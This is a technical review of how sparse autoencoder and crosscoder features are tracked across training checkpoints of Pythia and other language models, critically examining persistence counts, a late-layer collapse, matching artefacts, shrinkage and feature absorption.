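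Another of their counts weights each birth by the number of tokens on which the new latent fires. It is more convincing because it is a total rather than a rate. In Pythia-160M, it is about 1.29 million for the first transition, 154,000 for the second and 91,000 for the last four together. The first total is probably inflated, since dictionaries for an untrained model are especially hard to reproduce, but the count also falls after the second transition.

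Most of the tracks that last belong to broad latents, which fire in many contexts. Stecher and colleagues ranked the latents at step 1,000 by the entropy of their firing patterns. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the top quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. They suggest that a feature used in many contexts gets more training signal and is less likely to disappear.

The survival gap may also be partly due to how briefly the dictionaries were trained. The average latent fired only about 170 times during training. A latent that fires often receives many more updates, so the next dictionary is more likely to find it again. Training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint, as a control, would show how much of the gap this explains.

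Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other random initialisations, three for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%, and most were broad when they first appeared. The researchers don't report whether the same latents appeared each time. A fixed rule applied to similar data could well select about 50 latents each time even if they were largely different ones.

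They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a latent's firing at step 1,000 whether it would persist. Given one latent that persists and one that doesn't, the classifier picks the persistent one about 80% of the time. It is less useful for searching all the candidates, because only 37 of the 3,198 in Pythia-160M persist. Its top 37 choices include four of these, which is nine times better than chance, but an auditor who relied on it would miss most of the persistent latents.

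### Do persistent latents matter more?

To measure importance, Stecher and colleagues removed whole groups of latents from all four layers at once. They compared the persistent latents with two groups of about the same size. The first group was roots with shorter tracks, where a root is a latent whose firing pattern covers those of at least ten others. The second was leaves, which cover no other latents, chosen from the same layers and with similar firing rates. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, with 95% intervals.

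| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent latents | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, persistent latents and non-persistent roots differ by 0.33, but their intervals overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but if the two errors were independent, the interval for the difference would be roughly −0.16 to 0.82, which includes zero. Stecher and colleagues tested both groups on the same text, so the true interval may be narrower, but they don't report it.

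They also describe the persistent latents as having about 91 times the effect of the leaves. The denominator of that ratio is negative and indistinguishable from zero. In Pythia-410M, where all the intervals are narrow, the ratio is about 2.

The larger model provides better evidence that persistent latents matter, because removing them clearly harms performance more than removing either comparison group. Leaves were supposed to provide a baseline near zero, but removing them harms performance more than removing non-persistent roots, which doesn't fit the theory. A latent's place in the hierarchy therefore doesn't predict its importance in the way it seemed to in the smaller model.

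In Pythia-160M, 32 of the 51 persistent latents have reasonably clear meanings, such as a latent for words like "Although" and "However" at the start of a sentence. Removing all 32 raises the loss by 0.001 nats, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17. The other 19 include latents for encoding errors and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and removing those 19 raises the loss by 0.91 nats. At this size, nearly all the measured effect comes from latents that deal with how text is split into tokens. An auditor would be more interested in the readable latents, but removing them had no measurable effect.

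### Firing patterns and directions

Xu et al. and Stecher et al. both find that latents' directions settle later than their firing patterns. In SAE-Track, most latents' cosine similarity to their final direction starts low, rises in the middle of training and then levels off. Even latents whose meaning had already stabilised kept drifting in direction until late in the run. In Stecher et al.'s data, the persistent latents' firing patterns at step 1,000 already correlate strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions are still close to random relative to the final ones.

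Stecher and colleagues' method favours this result. They accept a match only if the firing patterns are similar, so every surviving track has fairly stable firing, but they don't select for stable directions. If they had matched by decoder cosine, the surviving tracks would have had stable directions instead. Differences between independently trained dictionaries may also add to the apparent change in direction.

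The drift in SAE-Track is more persuasive because a warm start tends to keep directions from moving. Some of the drift could still come from the extra training each dictionary receives. A researcher could measure that part by training a dictionary for another 15 million tokens on the checkpoint it already fits and seeing how far its latents move.

To test how much the change in direction matters, Stecher and colleagues also replaced the decoder directions of the final dictionary's persistent latents with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the latents did, so the later layers evidently can't use the old directions.

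Inaba and colleagues' injection experiment had a milder outcome, since directions from the finished model helped a much younger one. But their younger model had seen about 40 billion tokens, while Pythia has seen about 2 billion at step 1,000. Both results would make sense if directions change most in the first few billion tokens of training.

### The collapse in layer 11

Stecher and colleagues found no persistent latents in layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M. That layer had 612 active latents at step 80,000, 39 at step 120,000 and 37 at the end of training, though one passage of the paper puts the number before the drop at about 426. The other three layers they examined lost at most about a fifth of their active latents over the same period. Taken literally, the counts mean that hundreds of features in layer 11 died between one checkpoint and the next.

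Some of the change is certainly in the model, because it shows up in measurements that don't use a dictionary. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the average length of layer 11's activations rose from 62 to 99, while it fell in the other layers. Layer 11's largest coordinate dropped from 108 to 15. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations occupy, fell from 84 to 28, and then to 13 by the end of training.

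*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) provides independent evidence. It reports that in the Pythia family, only models with 160 million parameters or fewer have final-layer activations that nearly all point in similar directions, and that this alignment increases abruptly late in training. It also reports that the affected models quickly got worse at predicting Wikipedia text and never fully recovered, whereas Stecher and colleagues say that validation loss kept falling throughout the event in the model they studied.

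Low effective rank doesn't by itself mean that a model or its dictionary has failed. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes a small OLMo model whose effective rank collapsed gradually without any loss of performance. Layer 11 of Pythia-410M, in the middle of the network, ends training with an effective rank of 6, yet its dictionary works and contains persistent latents.

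One reason is that effective rank weights dimensions by their variance. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Suppose one of 768 directions accounts for 90% of the variance and the rest share the remainder equally. The effective rank is then only 2.7, although the activations vary in all 768 directions. The 767 low-variance directions may carry most of the information about the next word.

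The layer 11 dictionary probably misses much of what the model represents. Apart from a final normalisation, this layer's output goes straight to the unembedding, so whatever the model uses to predict the next token must be present there. The surviving latents fire on practically every token and can't do much to distinguish one context from another, yet the model still predicts text far better than it did at step 1,000.

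When Stecher and colleagues replaced layer 11's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model did worse than when they replaced every activation with the average. A dictionary trained to minimise squared error concentrates on the directions with the most variance, which in this layer may not be the ones that matter for prediction.

To test whether the dictionary was undertrained, Stecher and colleagues trained it ten times as long. The number of active latents rose only from 37 to 38, and the reconstructions became about as accurate as always predicting the average activation. They conclude that the collapse is a property of the layer's activations. But the longer run still used only 1.28 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Xu and colleagues use to update a dictionary that is already trained, so the dictionary may still have been undertrained.

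Most likely, the layer's geometry really changed and the detector then failed, so most of the recorded deaths are false. Xu and colleagues saw a related problem early in one GPT-2 run, where tracking was unreliable around the point when all activations became nearly parallel. Both cases are reasons to check the effective rank and the average cosine between random activations at every checkpoint before interpreting a wave of deaths.

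*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* scores survival more cautiously. It uses the higher of the old dictionary's score and the best match in a newly trained one, and counts a feature as gone only after a sustained absence. But the threshold is lenient, at half of the feature's own second-highest score, so a feature that never matches well can still be recorded as surviving for a long time.

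The same study found that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect can shift during training, usually toward earlier layers. A tracker that covers only one layer would record such a shift as a death. Stecher and colleagues have no dictionaries for layers 9 and 10 of Pythia-160M, where some of the missing features might still be detectable.

Using more checkpoints would also help. EleutherAI published one every 1,000 steps, so there are 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000 that Stecher and colleagues didn't use. A researcher could pick a few features whose latents vanished and, at each of these checkpoints, train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a known property from the activations. If the probes kept working after the latents vanished, the model still represented the features but the dictionary no longer captured them.

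## Does one dictionary for all checkpoints remove the matching problem?

A crosscoder gives all checkpoints a single set of latents, so there is nothing to match afterwards. Latent 512 is the same unit at step 1,000 and at step 143,000. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for comparing layers and models, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to training checkpoints in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. The association decision still happens, but during dictionary training, where the loss function determines which activity at one checkpoint shares a latent with which activity at another.

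### One code, many decoders

Run the same text through every checkpoint, and let $x^{(c)}(t)$ be the activation of checkpoint $c$ at token $t$. The crosscoder computes

$$z(t)=\sigma\Big(\sum_c W^{(c)}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{(c)}(t)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x^{(c)}(t)=W^{(c)}_{\text{dec}}\,z(t)+b^{(c)}_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but the crosscoder sums the encoders' outputs before it applies the activation function $\sigma$. Each token therefore gets one list of latent activations, the code $z(t)$, which every decoder uses. With 32 checkpoints, latent $i$ has one activation per token and 32 decoder directions $d_i^{(c)}$.

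In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_c\lVert x^{(c)}-\hat x^{(c)}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_c\sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i^{(c)}\rVert .$$

The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, so a crosscoder doesn't need to fix that length the way many sparse autoencoders do, and the length can differ between checkpoints.

Researchers read this length, the decoder norm, as the strength of the feature at each checkpoint. Suppose a latent fires on login code, but the model at step 500 has no such feature. A nonzero $d_i$ at step 500 would add something to the reconstruction that isn't in the activation, and would also increase the penalty, so training shrinks $d_i$. The norm therefore rises from near zero when a feature is born and falls back when it dies. Only the shape of this history is meaningful because, as *Learning to Read Out* explains, multiplying a latent's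 activations by a constant and dividing all its norms by the same constant leaves the reconstructions unchanged.

Ge and colleagues checked this reading by training a linear probe for each latent and checkpoint to predict from the model's activation whether the latent fires. If the norm measures strength, the probe should do badly where the norm is low. The correlation between probe error and norm averaged −0.867 across latents, with a standard deviation of 0.153. This is good evidence that the norm tracks how easily a given firing pattern can be read from each checkpoint. But the correlation may partly reflect one large change, because any two quantities that shift sharply around step 1,000 will correlate over the whole run.

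A norm can also change for reasons unrelated to the feature. Ge and colleagues scale all checkpoints' activations to the same average length. In a GPT-2 run, the vectors that encode a token's position are very large at first and account for most of that length, so latents that exist from the start seem to gain strength later.

A nonzero decoder norm may also reflect only a correlation. The code draws on all checkpoints, so a latent's activation might depend almost entirely on the later ones. The decoder for an early checkpoint would then predict the early model's typical activation on the tokens where the latent fires, whether or not that model had the feature. *fmxcoders* (2026) found a similar mismatch in crosscoders that span layers. Decoder norms were spread roughly evenly across layers, but each latent's activation depended on only one or two layers on average. The paper tested this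 by setting one layer's input to zero and measuring how much the latent's activation changed. A researcher could run the same test on checkpoints.

### Step 1,000 and after

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on middle-layer activations from 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens of text. Most latents follow one of two patterns. Some are present in the untrained model, dip and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Others start to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later points. The change around step 1,000 also appears in two other Pythia-160M runs with different seeds and in a GPT-2 run.

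Decoder directions change at about the same time. For most latents, the directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly orthogonal. After that, they rotate slowly enough that the final direction still resembles the one just after step 1,000. The initial weights can't explain this, because Ge and colleagues start every checkpoint's decoder from the same matrix, which should favour similar directions. But latents that form around step 1,000 have small norms before it, and the direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise.

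Most of the latents that form during training stay above a norm of 0.3 for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, this is not the same as 60% of training. A latent that forms at step 14,000 and lasts through the remaining 90% of training is present at only 12 checkpoints, or 38%. To pass 60%, a latent must be above the threshold at eight or more of the checkpoints before step 10,000, so most of these latents formed early and lasted.

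This differs greatly from what Stecher and colleagues found with independent dictionaries, where only about 2% of the latents active at the end of Pythia-160M's training counted as persistent. The two studies use different layers and criteria, but their methods also bias measured persistence in opposite directions. Independent dictionaries break tracks that should continue, while a crosscoder saves space by using one latent for as many checkpoints as possible.

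Sharing one dictionary doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Ge and colleagues also trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, and the crosscoder explained a similar share of the variance with a similar number of active latents.

### A latent whose effect vanishes and returns

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) use only two or three checkpoints per crosscoder, which they choose at points where accuracy or activations change sharply. They study Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They track how much each latent contributes to a grammar task, rather than its decoder norms. One such task is choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi".

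The indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}_i^{(c)}$ is the change in the model's preference for the correct verb when they remove latent $i$ from checkpoint $c$. They estimate it from gradients, which is much faster than removing latents one at a time. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$R_i^{(c)}=\frac{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^{(c)}\rvert}{\sum_{c'}\lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^{(c')}\rvert}.$$

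In Pythia-1B, a latent for prepositions has shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it matters for the task only at the last checkpoint. Latent 3852, which responds to "man" as a word or part of a word, has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Its effect on the task nearly disappears at 4 billion tokens and then returns.

The model may have stopped using this feature for agreement and later started again, perhaps because other features handled agreement in between. Or the feature may have kept its role while the crosscoder used a different latent for it at the middle checkpoint. The shares would be the same in either case. Few of the important latents have this pattern, and Bayazit and colleagues found that the ones that do were harder to interpret than others, with many firing on random tokens, punctuation or line breaks. This is a reason to suspect that the pattern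 comes from the dictionary, although latent 3852 itself has a fairly clear meaning.

The shares also ignore sign, so a latent that helps the model choose the right verb at one checkpoint and hurts it at another would look shared.

Bayazit and colleagues compared both measures with direct ablations of the ten most important latents for each kind of sentence. In Pythia-1B, the average rank correlation with the ablation results was 0.945 for the relative indirect effect and 0.787 for the relative decoder norm. A high correlation is expected for the indirect effect, because it measures nearly the same thing as ablation. The norm's average correlation suggests that it is a fair guide to a latent's importance, but its correlation was as low as 0.316 for one kind of sentence between the two earliest checkpoints.

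### The same method on weights

*Learning to Read Out* applies a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. For each token, the crosscoder takes that row from 32 checkpoints as input and produces one code. It therefore needs no text, and a latent's firing pattern is the set of vocabulary tokens that activate it.

To find when the matrix changes most, the study combines six measures, including changes in decoder norm and rotation of decoder directions, into a score that is high only when all six are high. In three Pythia models, the score peaks between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. When the study shifted the six measures in time relative to one another, few or none of the 200 shifted versions scored as high ($p=0.005$ for the 160M and 1B models and 0.04 for the 6.9B). In OLMo-2-7B,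 the score peaks 1 to 3% of the way through the first training stage, but this peak could be due to chance ($p=0.12$).

The timing was consistent in Pythia, where 20 of 21 dictionaries with different widths, sparsity settings and seeds gave the same window. It also fits the turn that Ge and colleagues found in activations, but both results come from small open models.

The histories of individual latents are much less robust. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24.1% of latents are strong early and then decay. When the study trained a new dictionary on 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Cutting the original histories to the same range still gives 25.4%, so the shorter range doesn't explain the drop. The model is the same, so whether a latent appears to decay depends on which checkpoints the crosscoder was trained on.

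Sparsity matters about as much. In one set of dictionaries for Pythia-160M, raising the sparsity penalty from 0.4 to 1.8 increased the share of persistent latents from 1% to 83%. Changing the seed moved such shares by only about one percentage point, so a researcher who reran the experiment with new seeds would get consistent results and might wrongly attribute them to the model rather than the penalty.

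### Does the loss prevent wrong associations?

Ge and colleagues argue that sharing one dictionary across all checkpoints should remove the matching problem. Putting unrelated features from different checkpoints into one latent would worsen the crosscoder's reconstruction because their firing patterns would conflict, and splitting one feature across several latents would waste space in the dictionary.

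The argument about unrelated features depends on how much their firing patterns overlap. Suppose one feature exists only at an early checkpoint and another only at a late one. They fire with equal strength on equally many tokens, and a share $o$ of each feature's tokens also activates the other. If one latent has to carry both, then even with the best choice of activations and norms it leaves a fraction

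$$\frac{1-o}{2}$$

of their total squared signal unexplained. With no overlap, the loss is half the signal, so the crosscoder has a strong reason to keep the features apart. At 80% overlap it is 10%, and at complete overlap it is zero.

A crosscoder matches features by firing pattern, much as Stecher and colleagues do with correlations. The features' directions don't affect the match, because no term in the loss compares $d_i^{(c)}$ between checkpoints. Suppose an early model has a feature that marks full stops as a type of punctuation, and a later model drops it but has a different feature that marks the same full stops as the end of a thought. The crosscoder could record the two as a single feature whose direction rotated.

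Ge and colleagues add that mixed latents would be hard to interpret, and that their latents are not. This is evidence against latents that mix features with different firing patterns, but it can't rule out the full-stop case, where the latent would still look interpretable because all its top examples would be full stops.

The argument about splitting is weaker. Take a latent that is active throughout training and replace it with two copies that fire on the same tokens, one with zero norm after checkpoint $C$ and the other with zero norm up to $C$. The reconstructions are the same, and so is the penalty:

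$$\sum_{c} z_i\lVert d_i^{(c)}\rVert=\sum_{c\le C} z_i\lVert d_i^{(c)}\rVert+\sum_{c> C} z_i\lVert d_i^{(c)}\rVert .$$

Ge and colleagues use a more elaborate penalty, but they also compute it separately for each latent and checkpoint, so the same result holds. The only disadvantage of splitting is that it uses an extra place in the dictionary, and a larger dictionary has more places available.

Their own data fit this. In the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, latents 66688, 53542 and 42307 all respond to long passages of repeated text. Each exists for one continuous period of training, and the periods don't overlap. After step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represents this concept at any checkpoint, but the total number of latents that represent it across checkpoints increases with dictionary size.

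Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to latents that fire often. They suggest that the firing patterns differ slightly between periods. This may well be true, since even a small difference would make splitting worthwhile when the penalty for it is so small. A researcher who counted births and deaths latent by latent would still record several of each for what is probably one feature. To find the latents that belonged together, Ge and colleagues had to search for decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which is a matching procedure.

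### When a feature changes what it responds to

In the simplest crosscoder, the code $z_i(t)$ is the same for every checkpoint, so a latent's direction and strength can change during training but its firing pattern can't.

Ge and colleagues and *Learning to Read Out* relax this a little. In their versions, latent $i$ counts as active at checkpoint $c$ only if its contribution exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, or equivalently

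$$z_i(t)>\frac{\theta_i}{\lVert d_i^{(c)}\rVert}.$$

The latent fires on more tokens as the norm grows, and stops firing on the tokens where its activation is weakest as the norm shrinks. For any two checkpoints, the set of tokens it fires on at one therefore contains the set at the other, so the latent can't gain some tokens while losing others.

Suppose the authentication feature responds to the word "authentication" at an early checkpoint and only to login code without that word at a later one. Two latents can represent this perfectly. One fires on the word, with a norm of 1 early and 0 later, and the other fires on login code, with a norm of 0 early and 1 later. A single latent would leave half the signal unexplained. If the feature is equally strong and frequent at both checkpoints, a single latent that fires on both kinds of text with a norm of one half at each checkpoint also has the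 same L1 penalty as the two latents. The crosscoder will therefore tend to learn one latent that fades and another that grows, and it would represent the death of one feature and the birth of an unrelated one in the same way.

| What happens in the model | What a crosscoder tends to show |
|---|---|
| A feature rotates but fires on the same tokens | One latent with a changing direction |
| Another feature takes over the same tokens | One latent with a changing direction |
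| A feature moves to different tokens | One latent fades and another grows |
| A feature vanishes and an unrelated one forms | One latent fades and another grows |
| A feature keeps its tokens and adds new ones | One latent stays and another grows beside it, or one latent grows |

This affects how we should read Bayazit and colleagues' report that, in the multilingual model BLOOM, features for single languages merge into features shared between languages during training. For example, a latent for the main verb in English sentences has shares of 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07 at the three checkpoints, while one for relative pronouns in five languages has nearly equal shares throughout. The languages listed for each latent come from the sentences that activate it most, and the crosscoder has only one set of activations for all three checkpoints, so no latent could have started out English and become multilingual.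 The results show that latents for single languages lose importance relative to multilingual ones, but they can't show that an English feature turned into a multilingual one. Inaba and colleagues' comparison of whole populations also left that question open.

### False births under the L1 penalty

The penalty can also make a latent seem to belong to only one checkpoint. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied this in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty found 3,176 latents with almost no decoder norm in the base model. These "chat-only" latents looked like concepts learned during chat training, but most of them were in the base model too.

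Minder and colleagues identify two causes. In complete shrinkage, the penalty pushes a weak feature's norm all the way to zero. Consider a latent that fires with activation 1, and let $s$ be the feature's true strength in one of the models. The norm $n$ that minimises $(s-n)^2+\lambda n$ is

$$n=\max\big(0,\ s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big),$$

so the crosscoder treats any feature with $s$ below $\lambda/2$ as absent. For checkpoints, this would make births look late. If a feature's strength at four checkpoints is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the recorded norms are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8.

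In latent decoupling, the base model's reconstruction contains the feature, but other latents represent it. In the extreme case, two latents have the same direction, one for each model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs. This is the same kind of split as the one between early and late checkpoints, and it also doesn't increase the training loss.

Their test, Latent Scaling, takes a chat-only latent and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

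$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_t\big\lVert \beta\,z_j(t)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-x^{\text{base}}(t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

They divide this by the corresponding number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To separate the two causes, they repeat the fit on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error. A shrunken feature appears in the error, and a decoupled one in the reconstruction.

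The remedy is BatchTopK, which has no norm penalty that could shrink useful norms to zero. Instead, it keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, up to an average of $k$ per token. This limit also discourages splitting, because two copies of a latent that fire on the same token count twice toward it. With BatchTopK, most chat-only latents passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also added latents' contributions to the base model's activations and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's predictions. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model and divided them in half by relative norm. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half with the more extreme norms closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, relative norm didn't identify the latents that closed more of the gap.

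Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders use the L1 penalty, so decoupling is a serious possibility for latent 3852. If another latent represents the feature at 4 billion tokens, then 3852 has almost no decoder norm there, and its indirect effect is close to zero because removing it changes almost nothing. Ge and colleagues' penalty levels off for large contributions, which reduces shrinkage of strong features, but it is nearly the same as L1 for small contributions. Their data may therefore also show births somewhat late.

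To settle such cases with Latent Scaling, a researcher would have to fit a new direction at each checkpoint, as Ge and colleagues do with their probes. Latent Scaling tests for the chat model's direction in the base model, which is reasonable because fine-tuning changes directions little. But between checkpoints on either side of step 1,000, it would miss a feature that had only rotated.

BatchTopK doesn't remove the limit on firing patterns. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted, and they leave this problem open.

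### Variants from 2026

More recent designs try to make crosscoders better at finding what differs between two models. According to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, BatchTopK still misses small changes from narrow fine-tuning. Rare features contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the available places go to common features that both models share. Their version reserves 80% of the latents for differences and trains these to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

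$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert (x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}})-(W^{\text{ft}}_{\text{dec}}-W^{\text{base}}_{\text{dec}})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, and $z_\Delta$ is the code with the shared latents set to zero. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that had 1 to 9 billion parameters and planted quirks, such as false beliefs or a secret word. The method found latents that controlled the quirks, whereas earlier crosscoders did not. Neighbouring checkpoints also differ only slightly, so an ordinary crosscoder might overlook a rare feature that forms late in training.

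In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary into shared latents and latents that only one model can use. They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but generally also reported more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. They also found that all the designs learn exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. A crosscoder whose training stops early could therefore miss features that exist at only some checkpoints.

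Neither design extends easily to a long series of checkpoints. Two models require three groups of latents. With 32 checkpoints, a feature could start at any one and end at the same or any later one, so there are 528 possible lifetimes, each needing its own group. Applying these designs to two checkpoints at a time would be more practical, but the researcher would then have to match latents between one pair and the next.

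### Cost and new checkpoints

A crosscoder's parameter count grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The one Ge and colleagues trained for Pythia-6.9B, with 32,768 latents and 32 checkpoints, has about 8.6 billion parameters, more than the model itself. Using all 154 public checkpoints would take about 41 billion. Separate dictionaries of the same size would need just as many in total, but a researcher can train them one at a time, whereas a crosscoder has to process all the checkpoints' activations on the same text together. Ge and colleagues divide the checkpoints among several processors, and they say the computing demand limits how finely they can follow training. For models with a billion parameters, Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on one A100 graphics processor takes 6 hours for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three.

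A new checkpoint is a problem for anyone monitoring a model during training. Its encoder adds a term to the sum that produces the code, so retraining the crosscoder can change the activations and histories of all existing latents. The Pythia-1B dictionary that started at step 256 shows how large such changes can be, although adding one late checkpoint would probably have a smaller effect than removing the earliest ones. If the new crosscoder starts from different random weights, the researcher also has to match its latents to the old ones.

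*Learning to Read Out* avoids retraining by interpolating between the encoders and decoders of neighboring checkpoints to reconstruct a checkpoint between them that its crosscoder wasn't trained on. For a Pythia-160M dictionary, the share of variance explained was within 0.011 of its value at the checkpoints used for training. But all eight test checkpoints came from step 10,000 or later, after the period of fastest change, and interpolation can't reconstruct checkpoints later than the last one in the dictionary.

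*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own outputs. It trains a crosscoder on three models and then uses it to examine additional student models. Similarly, a researcher could keep the existing latents and fit only a decoder for the new checkpoint, which is an ordinary regression. This would show whether the known latents are still present. But a feature that first forms at the new checkpoint would have no latent and would appear only as higher reconstruction error.

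## How do splits and merges look to a matching algorithm?

One-to-one assignment gives each latent at most one successor, so the tracker can't record that one latent split into two. Suppose an earlier dictionary has one latent for authentication and a later dictionary has two, one for login code and one for English prose about passwords. The tracker must either continue the old track through one of the new latents and record the other as a birth, or reject both and record a death.

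### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting means that one latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dictionary for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L", with no single latent for both. This does little harm as long as the researcher finds both latents.

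Absorption is harder to notice. A specific latent takes over some cases from a general one, and the general latent stops firing on them. In another Gemma dictionary, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on this token, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

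Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by asking the model for the word's first letter. Removing latent 1085 had a much larger effect on the answer than removing any other latent. After they deleted the probe's direction from latent 1085, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect.

Sparsity pressure causes this. Suppose a general feature and a specific one have perpendicular unit directions $g_0$ and $g_1$, and the specific feature is active only when the general one is. When both are active, representing them separately takes two latents with activation 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with direction $(g_0+g_1)/\sqrt2$ also reconstructs their sum perfectly, but with activation $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so training favours it. In an experiment with four artificial features, Chanin and colleagues' dictionary recovered all four when they fired independently. When one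 fired only together with another, the dictionary learned the combined latent.

This complicates matching by direction, because the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both $g_0$ and $g_1$. If an earlier dictionary had a separate latent for each feature, both latents would barely pass a gate of 0.7 for the same new latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some of their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts a case only if the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place, so the true rates are probably higher.

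### Splits in the model and splits in the dictionary

A split can reflect a change in the model during training. An early model might represent login code and prose about passwords the same way, and a later one might represent them separately. But a dictionary can also split a latent when the model hasn't changed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different widths for the same model, so none of the differences between them can come from training the model. For GPT-2, the widths ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents in a larger dictionary were new, such as one for "make sure", and adding them to a smaller dictionary improved its reconstructions. Others were finer versions of latents in the smaller dictionary, and some resembled several of its latents.

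Their example of the last kind has a small dictionary with six latents, for three colours and three shapes, and a large one with nine, for combinations such as "blue square". Each old latent has three children, and each new latent has two parents. If the nine combinations are equally common, and rare in the text as a whole, "blue square" has a correlation of about 0.58 with both "blue" and "square". One-to-one assignment with a gate of 0.5 would match each old latent to an arbitrary one of its three children and record the three unmatched combinations as births.

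To test whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Parts like these explained only 55% of the variance in the first dictionary's decoder directions, so they don't fully describe many of its latents.

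A checkpoint study normally keeps the dictionary's width fixed, but how finely the dictionary divides the model's features can still change. As the model learns more features, the same number of latents has to cover them. With an L1 penalty, the effective sparsity can also drift. If activations shrink by a factor of $c$, the squared error shrinks by $c^2$ and the penalty only by $c$, so the penalty counts $c$ times as much relative to the error. In layer 2 of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues measured an average activation length of 33.4 at step 40,000 and 13.6 at the end. An L1 objective with a constant $\lambda$ would therefore weight sparsity about 2.5 times as heavily at the end, unless the researcher rescaled the activations. Stecher and colleagues' TopK dictionaries avoid this problem.

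To find out where a split comes from, a researcher could train dictionaries of several widths at both checkpoints. If a wider dictionary splits the authentication latent at the earlier checkpoint, the model already made the distinction, and only the dictionary's resolution has changed. If no dictionary splits it at the earlier checkpoint but even a narrow one does at the later checkpoint, the model has probably changed. A linear probe that separates the two kinds of text is weaker evidence, because it could succeed on an untrained model just by recognising individual words.

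Crosscoders can also split a very active feature into latents for different periods of training, as Ge and colleagues found with their three latents for repeated text. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more periods even though the checkpoints were the same, so at least some of the splits come from the dictionary.

Ge and colleagues' sparsity penalty may also encourage frequent latents to split, but by content rather than by training period, because it treats each checkpoint separately. One of its terms grows with roughly the square of a latent's firing rate, so replacing one latent with two that each fire on half of its tokens would halve that term. Splits by period are easier to repair afterwards. The pieces follow one another without overlapping, so a tracker can link the end of one to the start of the next by ordinary one-to-one matching.

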